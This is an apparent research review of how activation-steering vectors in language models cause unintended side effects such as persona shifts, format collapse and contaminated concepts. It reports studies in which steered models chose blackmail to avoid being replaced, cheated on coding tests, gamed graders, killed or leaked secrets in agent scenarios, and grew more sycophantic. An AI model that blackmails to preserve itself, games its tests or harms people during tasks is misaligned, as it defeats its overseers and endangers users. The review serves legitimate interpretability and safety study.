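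However, the vectors from the models' own moves may not represent a general taste for risk. A vector made from one game kept only 7% of its effect on the other, so it may have encoded something closer to "turn over more cards". The study shows that self-description is a poor guide to behaviour in these games, but it doesn't identify a separate inner disposition that the questionnaires don't measure.

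Direct questions may not be enough to detect a shift in identity. A steered model could answer "I am an AI" when asked and still mention its years as a night nurse while giving advice about sleep. It could also claim to be human when asked but otherwise behave like the usual assistant. The role test used only direct questions about identity, so it can't show how often either happens. The gambling study can't either, because it did not look at identity and read its results from the probabilities of short answers. Identity also differs from risk-taking because a false claim to be human can mislead a user even if nothing else about the model changes.

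### What the tests leave out

The large test sets cover the four kinds of side effect very unevenly.

| Side effect | Ong and colleagues | Siu and colleagues | Goyal and Daumé | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona shift | Not scored | One test of human-like self-description | Not scored | Not scored |
| Genre shift | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| Format collapse | Scored as following a requested format | Not scored | Not scored | Scored with checkable instructions |
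| Incoherence | Screened out beforehand | Partly screened out beforehand | Scored with perplexity | Scored as fluency and relevance |

The closest thing to a persona measure is Siu and colleagues' anthropomorphism test, in which an AI judge looks for answers that describe the model as having human-like traits. It would probably catch a model that claimed to have feelings or a childhood, but it would miss a model that claimed to be an object, such as a bridge. The test is also one of four under social behaviours, so we can't tell from the 76% figure for that group how much human-like self-description changed.

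Ong and colleagues score how richly a model develops a story, how well it imitates a style and how consistent its tone is. A high storytelling score is desirable when the user asked for a scene about an astronaut, but the judge does not separately score an unwanted story about sleep. Their screening also removes the steering strengths at which text breaks down. This is reasonable for measuring other behaviours, but it means that the matrix contains little information about collapse.

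In principle, their forecasting method could cover persona shifts. It needs only a steering vector and a probe for the side effect, so someone could train a probe to recognise claims of a human past. Examples are hard to find, though, because an ordinary assistant rarely claims to have grown up in Alabama. The training text would have to include role-play, and a probe trained on assigned roles might not recognise a persona that appears without being assigned.

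## Do the examples used to build a vector put unintended concepts into it?

They often do, because a vector computed as a difference of means keeps every consistent difference between the two sets of examples, intended or not. In the clearest recent case, researchers built a vector to contrast automated grading with human grading, and a commenter found that it represented what the grader rewards at least as much as that contrast. But flawed examples don't explain every side effect. The same vector had almost no overlap with directions for ruthlessness or for exploiting loopholes, yet it made the model more violent and more likely to game its tests.

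### What averaging keeps

Suppose that a model represents each property of a text as a direction, and that these directions simply add up. A difference-of-means vector is then

v = Σ (share of the first set with the property − share of the second set with it) × the property's direction

Here is how this might work for a cheerfulness vector. All the numbers are invented.

| Property of the answer | Cheerful set | Flat set | Weight in v |
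|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful tone | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Longer than 200 words | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Tells an anecdote | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Mentions the speaker's own past | 40% | 5% | 0.35 |
| Is about sleep | 20% | 20% | 0 |

Sleep cancels out of v because it is equally common in both sets. The other properties remain, so adding v would also push the model towards long, anecdotal answers from a speaker with a personal history, such as the invented night nurse. The contamination would be hard to notice. If the properties' directions were equally long and at right angles to each other, v would still have a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the direction for cheerfulness alone.

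Such an imbalance can arise without anyone planning it. A model told to write cheerfully may also tell more anecdotes without being asked. Collecting more examples with the same imbalance doesn't help, because they produce the same weights.

### Balanced answer letters still matter

Researchers can balance the properties they think of. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, did this for multiple-choice questions in 40 datasets, using Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. The answer that showed the target behaviour was "A" in half of the examples and "B" in the other half. If a and b are the directions for the two letters, they should cancel:

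½(a − b) + ½(b − a) = 0

In many datasets, the vector still moved the model more strongly towards the wanted answer when that answer had a particular letter, such as B in a dataset about accepting correction and A in one about the model's awareness of itself. When the answers were "Yes" or "No", the vectors generally worked better towards "Yes". These factors explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but little in others.

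Tan and colleagues suspect that the vectors encode such accidental factors instead of the behaviour. Given the cancellation described above, it's also possible that the vector contains no letter component and the model responds to the same vector differently depending on the letter. Their test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, balancing a property across the examples doesn't guarantee that it will stop affecting the results.

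### The automated-grading vector

The contrast pairs in a September 2026 post, *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, look well controlled. Each of the 270 pairs contained the same task twice, such as a simple coding problem, once with a note that a script would check the answer and once with a note that a human would evaluate it. The researchers recorded the activations of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B at layer 36, just before the model began to write, and averaged the differences between the two versions. They added the resulting vector at every token position, using positive strengths to steer towards grading by a script and negative strengths to steer towards grading by a human.

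Both halves of each pair contained the same task, so its topic and difficulty could not enter the vector. Steering still made the model more or less violent, although the choice of grader has no obvious connection to violence. In role-play scenarios where an AI agent can let harm happen, steering towards the script grader made the model more willing to kill someone and to leak company secrets, while steering towards the human grader made it less willing to do either.

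The pattern was similar in Machiavelli, a collection of text adventures that tracks a player's ethical violations. Positive steering increased killing, physical harm and power-seeking. In one scene, a vampire charges at the player with a sword. When steered towards the script, the model shot the vampire, and its output gave the reason that shots to the head are usually the safest option in text adventures. When steered towards the human, it used supernatural charm instead, even though this consumed game resources, and the reason given was that a gunshot would violate norms.

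Positive steering also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The model sometimes worked out the correct answer, but then classified the question as trivia and chose the popular misconception because trivia tests often reward it. From its answers to 200 open-ended personality questions, an AI judge rated the steered model less agreeable, less open and more Machiavellian, meaning more willing to manipulate people for gain.

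Another test checked for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task well. The model was given a task and a grading instruction. Under negative steering, it was more likely to give a better answer that would score worse.

More evidence came from a coding test in which the researchers had accidentally left each project's later history, including the correct fix, available to the model. In 100 attempts under each condition, the model looked through this history 6 times when steered towards the human, 11 times without steering and 15 times when steered towards the script.

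The vector improved the model's behaviour in some ways. Steering towards the script reduced deception and manipulation in the text adventures and slightly reduced blackmail in the agent scenarios, but had no clear effect on refusals of harmful requests. In early tests that the researchers trust less, steering towards the human made the model more sycophantic and, on one set of impossible coding tasks, more likely to cheat.

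Strong steering towards the human also changed the format and genre of some answers. On competition mathematics problems, the model more often left its answer out of the required form or gave no final answer, and instead wrote warm, chatty prose about the problem ("happy to dive deeper"). When told to beat a powerful chess engine, it sometimes reinterpreted the match as a lesson and proposed to "treat the engine as a teacher". These changes appeared even though none of the contrast pairs included a request for warmth or conversation.

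The researchers looked for these qualities in the vector with the J-Lens, a tool that lists the words a direction promotes. The human end promoted words such as "thoughtful", "insightful" and "warmly", along with many tokens containing dashes. The script end promoted code formatting and computer vocabulary. These lists make the chatty mathematics answers less surprising, but little in them suggests the violence. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5.1 to predict their results, its predictions were no better with the word lists than with a description of the contrast pairs.

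### Who grades, and what the grader rewards

A commenter on the post noticed that the notes differed in two ways. In one pair, a script would check whether the answer matched the correct one, while a person would read it and rate how good it was. The notes therefore changed both the evaluator and the criterion. To separate them, the commenter wrote all four combinations for 48 tasks, such as naming the capital of Australia:

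| | Marks the answer correct or incorrect | Rates the answer's overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluator | MC | MQ |
| Human evaluator | HC | HQ |

If each pair of letters stands for the average activation under that note, the effect of the evaluator is the average of the two machine–human differences:

evaluator direction = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)] / 2

The effect of the criterion is the average of the two correctness–quality differences:

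criterion direction = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)] / 2

When we add them, HC and MQ cancel:

evaluator + criterion = (2MC − 2HQ) / 2 = MC − HQ

The original pairs contrast a machine that checks correctness with a human who judges quality, or MC − HQ. The original vector is therefore the sum of the two directions, apart from differences in tasks and wording. The algebra doesn't show how much each direction contributes, so the commenter compared the original vector with both, and with several other directions built from short notes or instructions.

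| Direction | Cosine similarity with the original vector |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt version of the whole vector (MC − HQ) | 0.863 |
| Criterion: correctness or quality | 0.757 |
| Evaluator: machine or human | 0.661 |
| Machine or human stores the answer, with no evaluation | 0.535 |
| Mechanical or warm style | 0.342 |
| Optimise the metric or the user's purpose | 0.275 |
| Simulated benchmark or real work | 0.274 |
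| Ruthless or ethical | 0.018 |
| Look for loopholes or avoid them | 0.005 |
| Grading mentioned or not mentioned | 0.000 |

The criterion, which the researchers did not intend to vary, is slightly more prominent than the evaluator. A note about who will store the answer also gives a fairly high similarity, so part of the evaluator direction seems to be a general contrast between machines and humans. Some tone is present too.

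The evaluator and criterion directions must overlap, so these numbers can't be read as percentages of the vector. If the directions were at right angles, the squares of the vector's similarities with them would add up to at most 1, but 0.661² + 0.757² is about 1.01.

Together the two directions capture 87% of the original vector's length. The rest may come from the original tasks or wording rather than from noise. The commenter used fewer tasks and worded each note in three ways instead of twelve, and even the rebuilt vector did not match the original exactly.

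### What each part does

The commenter then removed the overlap from each direction and steered with the remainder. This table shows the results at strengths of −0.1 and +0.1, where positive values steer toward a machine, correctness or both.

| Test | Whole vector | Evaluator only | Criterion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of killing in the agent scenario | 54% → 88% | 72% → 72% | 56% → 78% |
| Rate of leaking secrets | 72% → 88% | 72% → 72% | 50% → 92% |
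| Reward-hacking gap | 13 → 23 | 12 → 23 | 18 → 15 |
| TruthfulQA score | 0.870 → 0.823 | 0.870 → 0.838 | 0.848 → 0.842 |

The harm in the agent scenarios, including the killing, came from the promise of a right-or-wrong mark. The reward hacking and most of the loss of truthfulness came from the use of a machine as the evaluator. Attributing all of these changes to "automated grading" would therefore give the wrong cause for the killing.

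The two parts sometimes had opposite effects on personality. These are the judge's scores out of 100 at a strength of +0.3:

| Trait | Unsteered | Whole vector | Evaluator only | Criterion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 77 | 62 | 68 | 70 |
| Machiavellianism | 34 | 34 | 44 | 27 |
| Psychopathy | 5 | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| Power-seeking | 19 | 33 | 42 | 13 |

The whole vector did not change Machiavellianism here, although the original post reported an increase. Applied separately, one part changed it by 10 points and the other by 7 points in the opposite direction. The side effects of two concepts can therefore cancel out when a vector combines them, so finding no change in one trait doesn't show that the examples were free of unintended concepts.

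The commenter called this replication rushed and only briefly checked the code, which Claude wrote. The scenario rates are also noisy. At the lower strength, a random vector changed the leaking rate by 16 points, as much as the whole vector did. The criterion's 42-point effect on leaking is harder to attribute to noise. The finding that the pairs mixed two concepts is more reliable than any of these rates because it follows from the wording of the notes.

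### What the pairs don't explain

The vector has near-zero similarity with ruthlessness and loophole-seeking, which is the most puzzling part of the decomposition. The examples put information about grading into the vector, which changed the model's behaviour, but they did not add a direction for bad conduct, at least not one that could be found using the commenter's instructions.

Another commenter suggested a possible reason: a right-or-wrong mark makes any situation look like a test or a game with no real victims. The vampire example fits this explanation, and the similarity of 0.274 with the contrast between a benchmark and real work gives it modest support. The researchers instead favour a persona shift, which could be a shared cause even if the pairs don't contain it.

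In the discussion, the researchers also tested whether the trouble came from adding the automated grader or from removing the human one. Let N be the average activation with no note, A with the note about a script and H with the note about a human. The original vector can then be written as

A − H = (N − H) − (N − A)

The two differences on the right were similar in length and had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The researchers suggest that they share a component for the presence of any grader, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The commenter found a similarity of zero for merely mentioning grading, which also suggests that the contrast pairs kept this general concept out of the vector.

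The vector N − H contains no automated grader. In the agent scenarios, steering with it towards the human note still reduced harm, but steering away from the note did not increase harm as it had with the original vector. The increase therefore seems to need the note about a script. Results in the text adventures were less consistent, with some effects disappearing and others changing direction.

Another reader asked whether any contrast between robots and humans would do the same. The researchers agreed that they should test this and mentioned preliminary results for a vector that contrasts an AI grader with a script. That vector influenced some of the same behaviours although neither grader was human, so a machine–human contrast is unlikely to fully explain the effect. All of these results come from one fairly small model.

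### Five intended traits, one main effect

Examples for different traits can also overlap in meaning. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built vectors in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B for five traits of AI agents: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. Each vector came from prompts designed to bring out its trait strongly or weakly.

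To build these vectors, Yap trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, then trained a probe that used the autoencoder's features to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Yap then combined the features' directions according to the probe's weights. Like a difference of means, a probe can pick up anything that separates the examples.

Yap then ran the model on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. The effects below are measured in standard deviations at a steering strength of 2.

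| Vector | Effect on its own trait | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +0.94 | +0.94 |
| Tool use | +0.62 | +0.68 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | +1.29 |
| Risk-taking | +0.40 | +1.29 |
| Deference | −0.52 | +0.52 |

Every vector, including the one for deference, made the model score higher on autonomy. Yap concludes that the five traits reduce to a single "agency axis", which runs from asking the user to acting alone.

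The examples may have contributed. Yap defines autonomy as including not asking for permission, and persistence as including reluctance to escalate a problem. A prompt written for either trait could easily describe a model that doesn't ask for help. But if the examples had put one shared component into all five vectors, the vectors should point in similar directions, and their highest cosine similarity was only 0.086. Most of the vectors came from different layers, which makes their directions hard to compare, but the two from the same layer were also nearly orthogonal (−0.065), so vectors with different directions seem to have produced similar behaviour.

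However, Yap's measure of autonomy exaggerates the pattern. A run counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, so a model that stopped using tools altogether received the maximum score. The persistence and risk vectors mainly suppressed questions to the user without replacing them with other actions, so their scores of +1.29 are poor evidence of agency. Deference was the same measure reversed, which is why its vector has equal and opposite effects in the table.

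The other three vectors did produce more action. With the autonomy vector, the average number of actions other than asking the user rose from 0.30 to 2.10 per task. "One axis" fairly describes the shared tendency to act, but the type of action depended on the vector. Running code made up 48% of tool calls under the autonomy vector and none in the unsteered model, while the tool-use vector at a higher strength led to web searches 88% of the time.

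Examples can also produce a vector that separates prompts well but does not cause the matching behavior. The risk and tool-use probes came from the same layer and separated their prompts almost equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792, where 1 is perfect), but only the tool-use vector produced new actions. The risk vector, built from bold and cautious prompts, did not make the model act boldly.

### Style vectors outside their original task

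A vector that contains something specific to the task in its examples should work less well on other tasks. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown tested this in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (July 2026), using difference-of-means vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B for 36 writing styles, from bullet points and emojis to archaic language.

The examples were answers to general questions, such as how to make a good cup of coffee, written with instructions either to use a style or to avoid it. Subbiah and colleagues tuned each vector's layer and strength on similar questions, then applied the vectors while the models wrote summaries and emails based on supplied documents.

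Many styles weakened in the new tasks, especially in summaries. Addressing the reader as "you" and organising text under headers transferred poorly in both models. Tweet style, however, was among the least effective styles on the original questions and became much stronger in the new tasks.

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the vectors may capture aspects of a style that depend on the task. For example, answers to the coffee questions give advice, so writing to "you" means telling the reader what to do, and a vector may represent that along with the pronoun. A news summary doesn't give instructions, so that part of the vector would not apply.

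The drop could also have other causes. Summaries are impersonal, so a personal style may be harder to induce in them even if the vector contains no unintended concepts. For the new task, Subbiah and colleagues also switched from a judge that scores a style from 0 to 100 to one that scores it from −2 to 2. And they chose each vector's settings by its performance on five of the original questions, so some decline on new material was likely. The results are good evidence that a vector's effects on one task don't carry over reliably to another, but weaker evidence about what the vector contains.

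Comparing vectors for the same behaviour gives more direct evidence. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B using seven prompt formats. For the same behaviour, different formats gave vectors that worked about equally well but pointed in noticeably different directions. At most one of those directions can represent the behaviour alone. A researcher who checked only the intended effect would have no reason to prefer one vector to another, even if their side effects differed.

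### Emotion vectors made from short stories

Emotion vectors could pick up an unintended genre because the examples used to build them are often fiction. For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, including "happy" and "brooding". They then fed the stories back into the model and used its activations to derive a vector for each emotion.

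Whether such a vector contains the genre depends on what we compare the examples with. If we compare sad stories with ordinary text, the difference includes whatever makes them stories, as the fantasy vector from Jorgensen and colleagues did. If we compare them with stories about other emotions, most of that cancels out, but differences between kinds of story can remain. For example, stories about brooding may have more night scenes and slower prose than stories about excitement, and a vector computed as a difference of means would include both of these differences.

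The wording of the examples is another possible confound. Keeman (2026) argues in *Whether, Not Which* that earlier studies of emotion in language models all used text with explicit emotion words. A direction found this way might respond to the word "devastated" rather than to a devastating situation.

One of Anthropic's tests addresses part of this worry. A user says they have taken some Tylenol and asks for advice. Only the size of the dose varies between prompts, so neither an emotion word nor a storytelling style can explain changes in the vectors' activity. As the dose approached life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The test shows that the vectors respond to danger in an ordinary conversation, but they could still contain some leftover style that appears when researchers steer with them.

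The steered text that Anthropic describes does not look like fiction. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced by another AI system and could blackmail the executive responsible. It chose blackmail 22% of the time without steering, and more often with the "desperate" vector. Subtracting the "calm" vector produced outbursts such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH." In coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, subtracting "calm" increased cheating and produced capitalised exclamations. Adding "desperate" increased cheating by about as much, but the reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical.

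That last result counts against a strong story component in the vectors, because a push towards fiction should have been visible in the prose. The capital letters that appeared when calm was reduced resemble the damage from the passion vector in Qwen2.5-7B, but they could also be how a very agitated character writes. However, Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate emotion, and its summary gives no score for how often steered answers gained a narrator, a scene or dialogue. Comparing that score on ordinary questions for vectors built from stories and vectors built from non-fiction would show whether the genre of the examples carries over into the vector.

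## Why can one push change many behaviours at once?

Even a vector that captured only the intended trait could have side effects, so flawed examples can't be the whole explanation. The push may change what the model infers about its situation, the trait may be linked to others that occur in the same kind of character, or later layers may receive activations unlike any they normally process. Unusual activations probably explain much of the incoherence under strong steering. The first two possibilities better explain fluent changes such as a new persona, but the evidence for them is less direct.

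### The push may change what the model infers

A language model has to infer from its prompt what kind of text it is continuing. If the text so far sounds like a villain, everything a villain might say becomes more likely. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that steering acts on the same inference.

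In their account, the model assigns a probability to a concept such as "the speaker is a psychopath", which they call its belief. Examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept. Steering changes how probable the concept was before any evidence. Both add to the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the concept applies divided by the probability that it doesn't:

log-odds = b + aα + γNᵖ

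Here b is the model's starting point, α is the steering strength and a is the effect of each unit of strength. N is the number of examples in the prompt that fit the concept, and γ and p determine how much they add. Because p is below 1, each new example adds less than the one before. The terms are added together, so a push has the same effect on the answer as some number of extra examples.

This formula can produce sudden changes. Suppose the log-odds of the invented night nurse start at −4 and rise by 2 with each unit of steering strength. Suppose also that the ordinary assistant admits to being an AI 95% of the time and the nurse 5%, that the assistant tells an anecdote 5% of the time and the nurse 75%, and that the assistant gives a requested list 90% of the time and the nurse 30%.

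| Steering strength | Log-odds of the nurse | Chance of the nurse | Admits to being an AI | Tells an anecdote | Gives the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 93% | 6% | 89% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 84% | 13% | 83% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 16% | 67% | 37% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 7% | 74% | 31% |

Increasing the steering strength from 0 to 1 raises the chance of the nurse persona by 10 percentage points, and increasing it from 1 to 2 raises the chance by another 38, so a researcher who stopped at 1 could easily think the vector was safe. All three behaviours change together, although the vector needn't contain a separate component for any of them.

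Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic and two kinds of nihilist. For each persona, the model had to answer yes or no to whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. "No" fitted the persona for half the statements, so a vector that merely encouraged "yes" would not have worked. They put up to 128 example answers in the prompt, varied the strength of a difference-of-means vector, and recorded the probability of each answer.

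The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the average answers at strengths not used to fit it. It did about as well in Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. It also predicted how many examples the model needed before the persona became more likely than not.

However, the curve could fit well even if the model has nothing like a belief. If the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" grows at a steady rate as the push gets stronger, the probabilities will follow the same S-shaped curve. Bigelow and colleagues also measured only answers about the persona they were steering towards, so they did not check whether unrelated behaviours changed at the same strength, as happens in the invented table.

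The formula held only for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for the three darker personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the nihilists. With much stronger steering, the answers fell to chance level, even after many examples.

Another objection is that steering and prompting differ inside the model. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. The proof alone is a weak objection because it would apply even to a tiny random change to the activations, and it doesn't show how close a prompt could come.

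Their experiments on three models of about a billion parameters or fewer are more informative. When they searched for the prompt whose activations were closest to the steered ones, they usually recovered the original prompt, even under strong steering. They also tried prompts with up to 64 examples of the model obeying harmful requests. With enough examples, the model began to obey, as it did when they steered against refusal, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. A long prompt may shift activations for many reasons, so the distance is a crude measure. Still, prompting and steering seem to produce similar answers through different activations. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues could therefore correctly predict a model's answers without describing what happens inside it.

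Some of the stranger side effects look as if the model inferred that it was in a different situation. One vector, found without searching for a particular concept, made a model answer questions about cats as if they were about Minecraft. The automated-grading vector may have made violent scenes seem like tests. Neither result shows that the model misread its situation, but a misreading would explain why so many other behaviours changed.

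### Traits may come bundled in characters

A model learns from text in which traits occur together, so it may represent whole characters as well as separate traits. Lu and colleagues' map of 275 roles makes this plausible. If so, steering towards one trait could bring in the rest of a character, and traits nobody targeted could change when a model is steered towards a character.

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. They used existing vectors from Lu and colleagues' collection, each representing the difference between the model in a role and the model as its usual assistant. For comparison, they built a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 labelled pairs.

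The test used 300 philosophical questions. In each, the user gave an opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which agreed with the user. Each question was shown with the answers in both orders because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time. The score was the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other. Without steering, the score was 1.01 in Gemma 2 27B and 3.00 in Qwen 3 32B. The table shows how much each vector changed the score.

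| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy vector, subtracted | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Sceptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Ten random vectors, average | −0.15 | −0.76 |

On average, the three role vectors achieved 68% of the sycophancy vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, even though they pointed in quite different directions from it (absolute cosine similarities were below 0.17). In a small follow-up test with the sceptic and judge vectors, Qwen still gave the right answer for all 16 factual claims, half of them true and half false, so the vectors didn't make it contradict everything. One would expect this from a character who questions opinions but accepts facts.

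The 98% figure for Qwen is less impressive than it looks because random vectors also reduced the model's sycophancy. Their effects varied so much that the three roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations from the random average. The result was also weaker in Qwen when measured by the share of agreeing answers, which the judge vector reduced by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the sycophancy vector. On this measure, the three roles averaged about 62% of the sycophancy vector's effect in Qwen, but slightly more than 100% in Gemma.

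One prediction of the bundling explanation also failed. If the sceptic role makes the model less agreeable, the peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator roles should make it more agreeable. In Gemma, their average effect was only +0.03. Qwen was a poor test because it already agreed with the user 84% of the time. Two other roles, scientist and contrarian, reduced sycophancy in both models, but Kelkar and colleagues had to steer towards them in Gemma and away from them in Qwen. They left these two out of the main averages, so those averages make the roles look more consistent than they were.

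In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied how bad behaviour spreads from one subject to another. They trained Qwen 2.5 14B on dangerous medical advice, such as telling a methamphetamine user that withdrawal needs no professional support. They then built a difference-of-means vector from the trained model's activations on bad and good answers to medical questions, and added it to the original model one layer at a time, at seven strengths from 1 to 8. They measured unsafe answers about medicine and four other subjects.

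Steering at the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, both about medicine and about the other subjects. Steering at early or late layers often had little effect. Mukherjee and colleagues excluded any setting where at least a quarter of the answers were degenerate, so general incoherence is unlikely to explain the result.

This is clear evidence that the vector's effect isn't confined to medicine, but weaker evidence that different traits come bundled. Both sets of answers were about medicine, so subtracting one from the other should largely remove the subject and leave something like "give dangerous advice". Dangerous advice about home repairs is then the intended effect in a new setting. A model that also claimed a human past or began to write like a villain would be stronger evidence of bundling. The vector also came from a model whose training on bad advice had already affected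 its answers on other subjects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has a similar limitation. It builds its vectors by subtracting an original model's activations from a fine-tuned model's on identical prompts, so they can contain anything the training changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments without steering suggest that bundles, if they exist, aren't fixed. They trained five models on bad advice with many different settings and compared the rate of unsafe answers in the training subject with the rate in another subject:

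z(other subject) = intercept + slope × z(training subject)

Here z converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For medicine and home repairs, a single line fitted all five models closely (R² = 0.97), as expected if unsafe advice in the two subjects had a shared cause. But the slope was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. Under steering, the slope did not vary consistently with the layer.

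The main objection to the bundling explanation is that "persona" can explain almost any result after the fact. If steering towards a sceptic reduces sycophancy, we can say that sceptics challenge people, but we could equally have explained an increase by saying that sceptics doubt their own opinions. Mukherjee and colleagues define a persona as any consistent pattern of behaviour with a short description, which makes giving unsafe advice a persona by itself. The explanation is only useful if it predicts, before anyone steers the model, which traits will change. Also, the largest pattern in the side effects that Ong and colleagues report is a shift between terse and elaborate answers, which doesn't sound much like a character.

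### A strong push may take activations out of their normal range

Later layers learned to process the activations that earlier layers normally produce. A large push can move activations outside their normal range, and the later layers may then respond in ways unrelated to the intended concept.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could happen in a tiny network that sorts inputs into categories A and B. Subtracting the average B input from the average A input gives the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One unit in the next layer adds the first two numbers of its input, subtracts the last two, and outputs 0 if the result is negative.

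| Input | Sum | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| First B input plus the vector: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The unit is inactive for every natural input, including those from A, but steering activates it. This alone makes the network classify the steered B input as A, so the steering appears to work, but it uses a pathway that natural A inputs never use. Grant and colleagues then connect the same unit to a third category, C. As a side effect, steering with the vector for A now moves the input into C in some contexts, although the context alone wouldn't have done so.

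In measurements of real language models, several common interventions, including adding a difference of means, moved activations further from the natural distribution than ordinary variation would. This isn't always harmful, because the unusual part may not affect later layers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how often hidden pathways matter in practice.

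The most direct test is to move steered activations back towards their normal range and see what improves. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, on a billion activations from ordinary web text. They mixed steered activations with random noise, then used the diffusion model to remove the noise. This brought the activations closer to natural ones while keeping much of the steered meaning.

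In Llama 8B, this correction produced stronger traits at the same fluency, for both sparse autoencoder features and vectors for three character traits. In one example, a feature for scientific testing made the model repeat "the determination of the method for", and the correction restored a readable sentence. In positive-sentiment tests on a smaller Llama, the correction helped most when the push was longer than the average activation. Unusual activations therefore seem to cause some of the damage from strong steering.

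The correction doesn't necessarily remove a persona or genre shift. When Luo and colleagues steered the model towards evil and asked for its view on privacy, its answers were theatrical both with and without the correction. The corrected answer began "I am but a humble observer" and later mentioned "screams of despair". This is one selected example, and the corrected version used stronger steering. But web text contains many villains, so a theatrical voice can be well within a model's normal range.

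Other studies support the explanation less directly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested steering on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving activations in a straight line, the usual method, produced less natural outputs than moving them along the curve on which the model's own activations lie.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, extend the formula of Bigelow and colleagues to strong steering. They multiply the effect of the push by a "validity" factor, D, which falls as the activation leaves its normal range:

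log-odds = (aα + c) × D(α) + b, where D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)⁻ᵠ

The constant c reflects the unsteered activation, α₀ is the strength at which validity is highest, and L and q control how fast it falls. If a = 2, L = 4, q = 1 and the other constants are 0, then at strengths of 1, 2 and 6, validity is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and the log-odds are 1.6, 2.0 and 1.2. The intended effect rises and then falls, as the humour scores did in Izawa and colleagues' recycling example.

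Curves of this kind fitted Xu and colleagues' results well, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. Xu and colleagues also modelled the model's total probability for two suitable answers, one with the concept and one without. This total fell as the push grew in either direction. They assumed that leaving the normal range caused the decline but did not measure the distance from that range, and a flexible curve can fit a rise and fall whatever the cause.

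Pushing activations outside their normal range is a good explanation for collapse, but it doesn't explain fluent side effects at moderate strengths well. If unusual activations were the main cause of side effects, random vectors of the same length should often cause similar ones. They can at extreme strengths, as in Kelkar and colleagues' study, where a random vector at ten times the roles' strength reduced all 16 of Qwen's factual answers to repetition. But in Ong and colleagues' much gentler tests, random vectors changed almost nothing, while vectors for particular behaviours had dozens of side effects.

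### How to tell the explanations apart

More than one explanation may be right. For example, a model could infer which character is speaking, and that character could have several linked traits. A stronger push could then make the character incoherent. But the explanations predict different results in some experiments.

| Experiment | Changed inference | Bundled traits | Unusual activations |
|---|---|---|---|
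| Add prompt examples that contradict the new persona or situation | All the side effects fade together, after a number of examples that the formula predicts | Traits of the same character fade together, but not necessarily at the predicted point | The examples help little |
| Have people list a character's traits, then steer towards one of them | Side effects depend on what the prompt makes plausible | The other listed traits appear across many prompts | The list predicts nothing |
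| Move activations back into their normal range while keeping the intended effect equally strong | Side effects remain | Side effects remain | Side effects mostly disappear |
| Use random vectors that take activations equally far from their normal range | Few of the same side effects | Few of the same side effects | Similar side effects |

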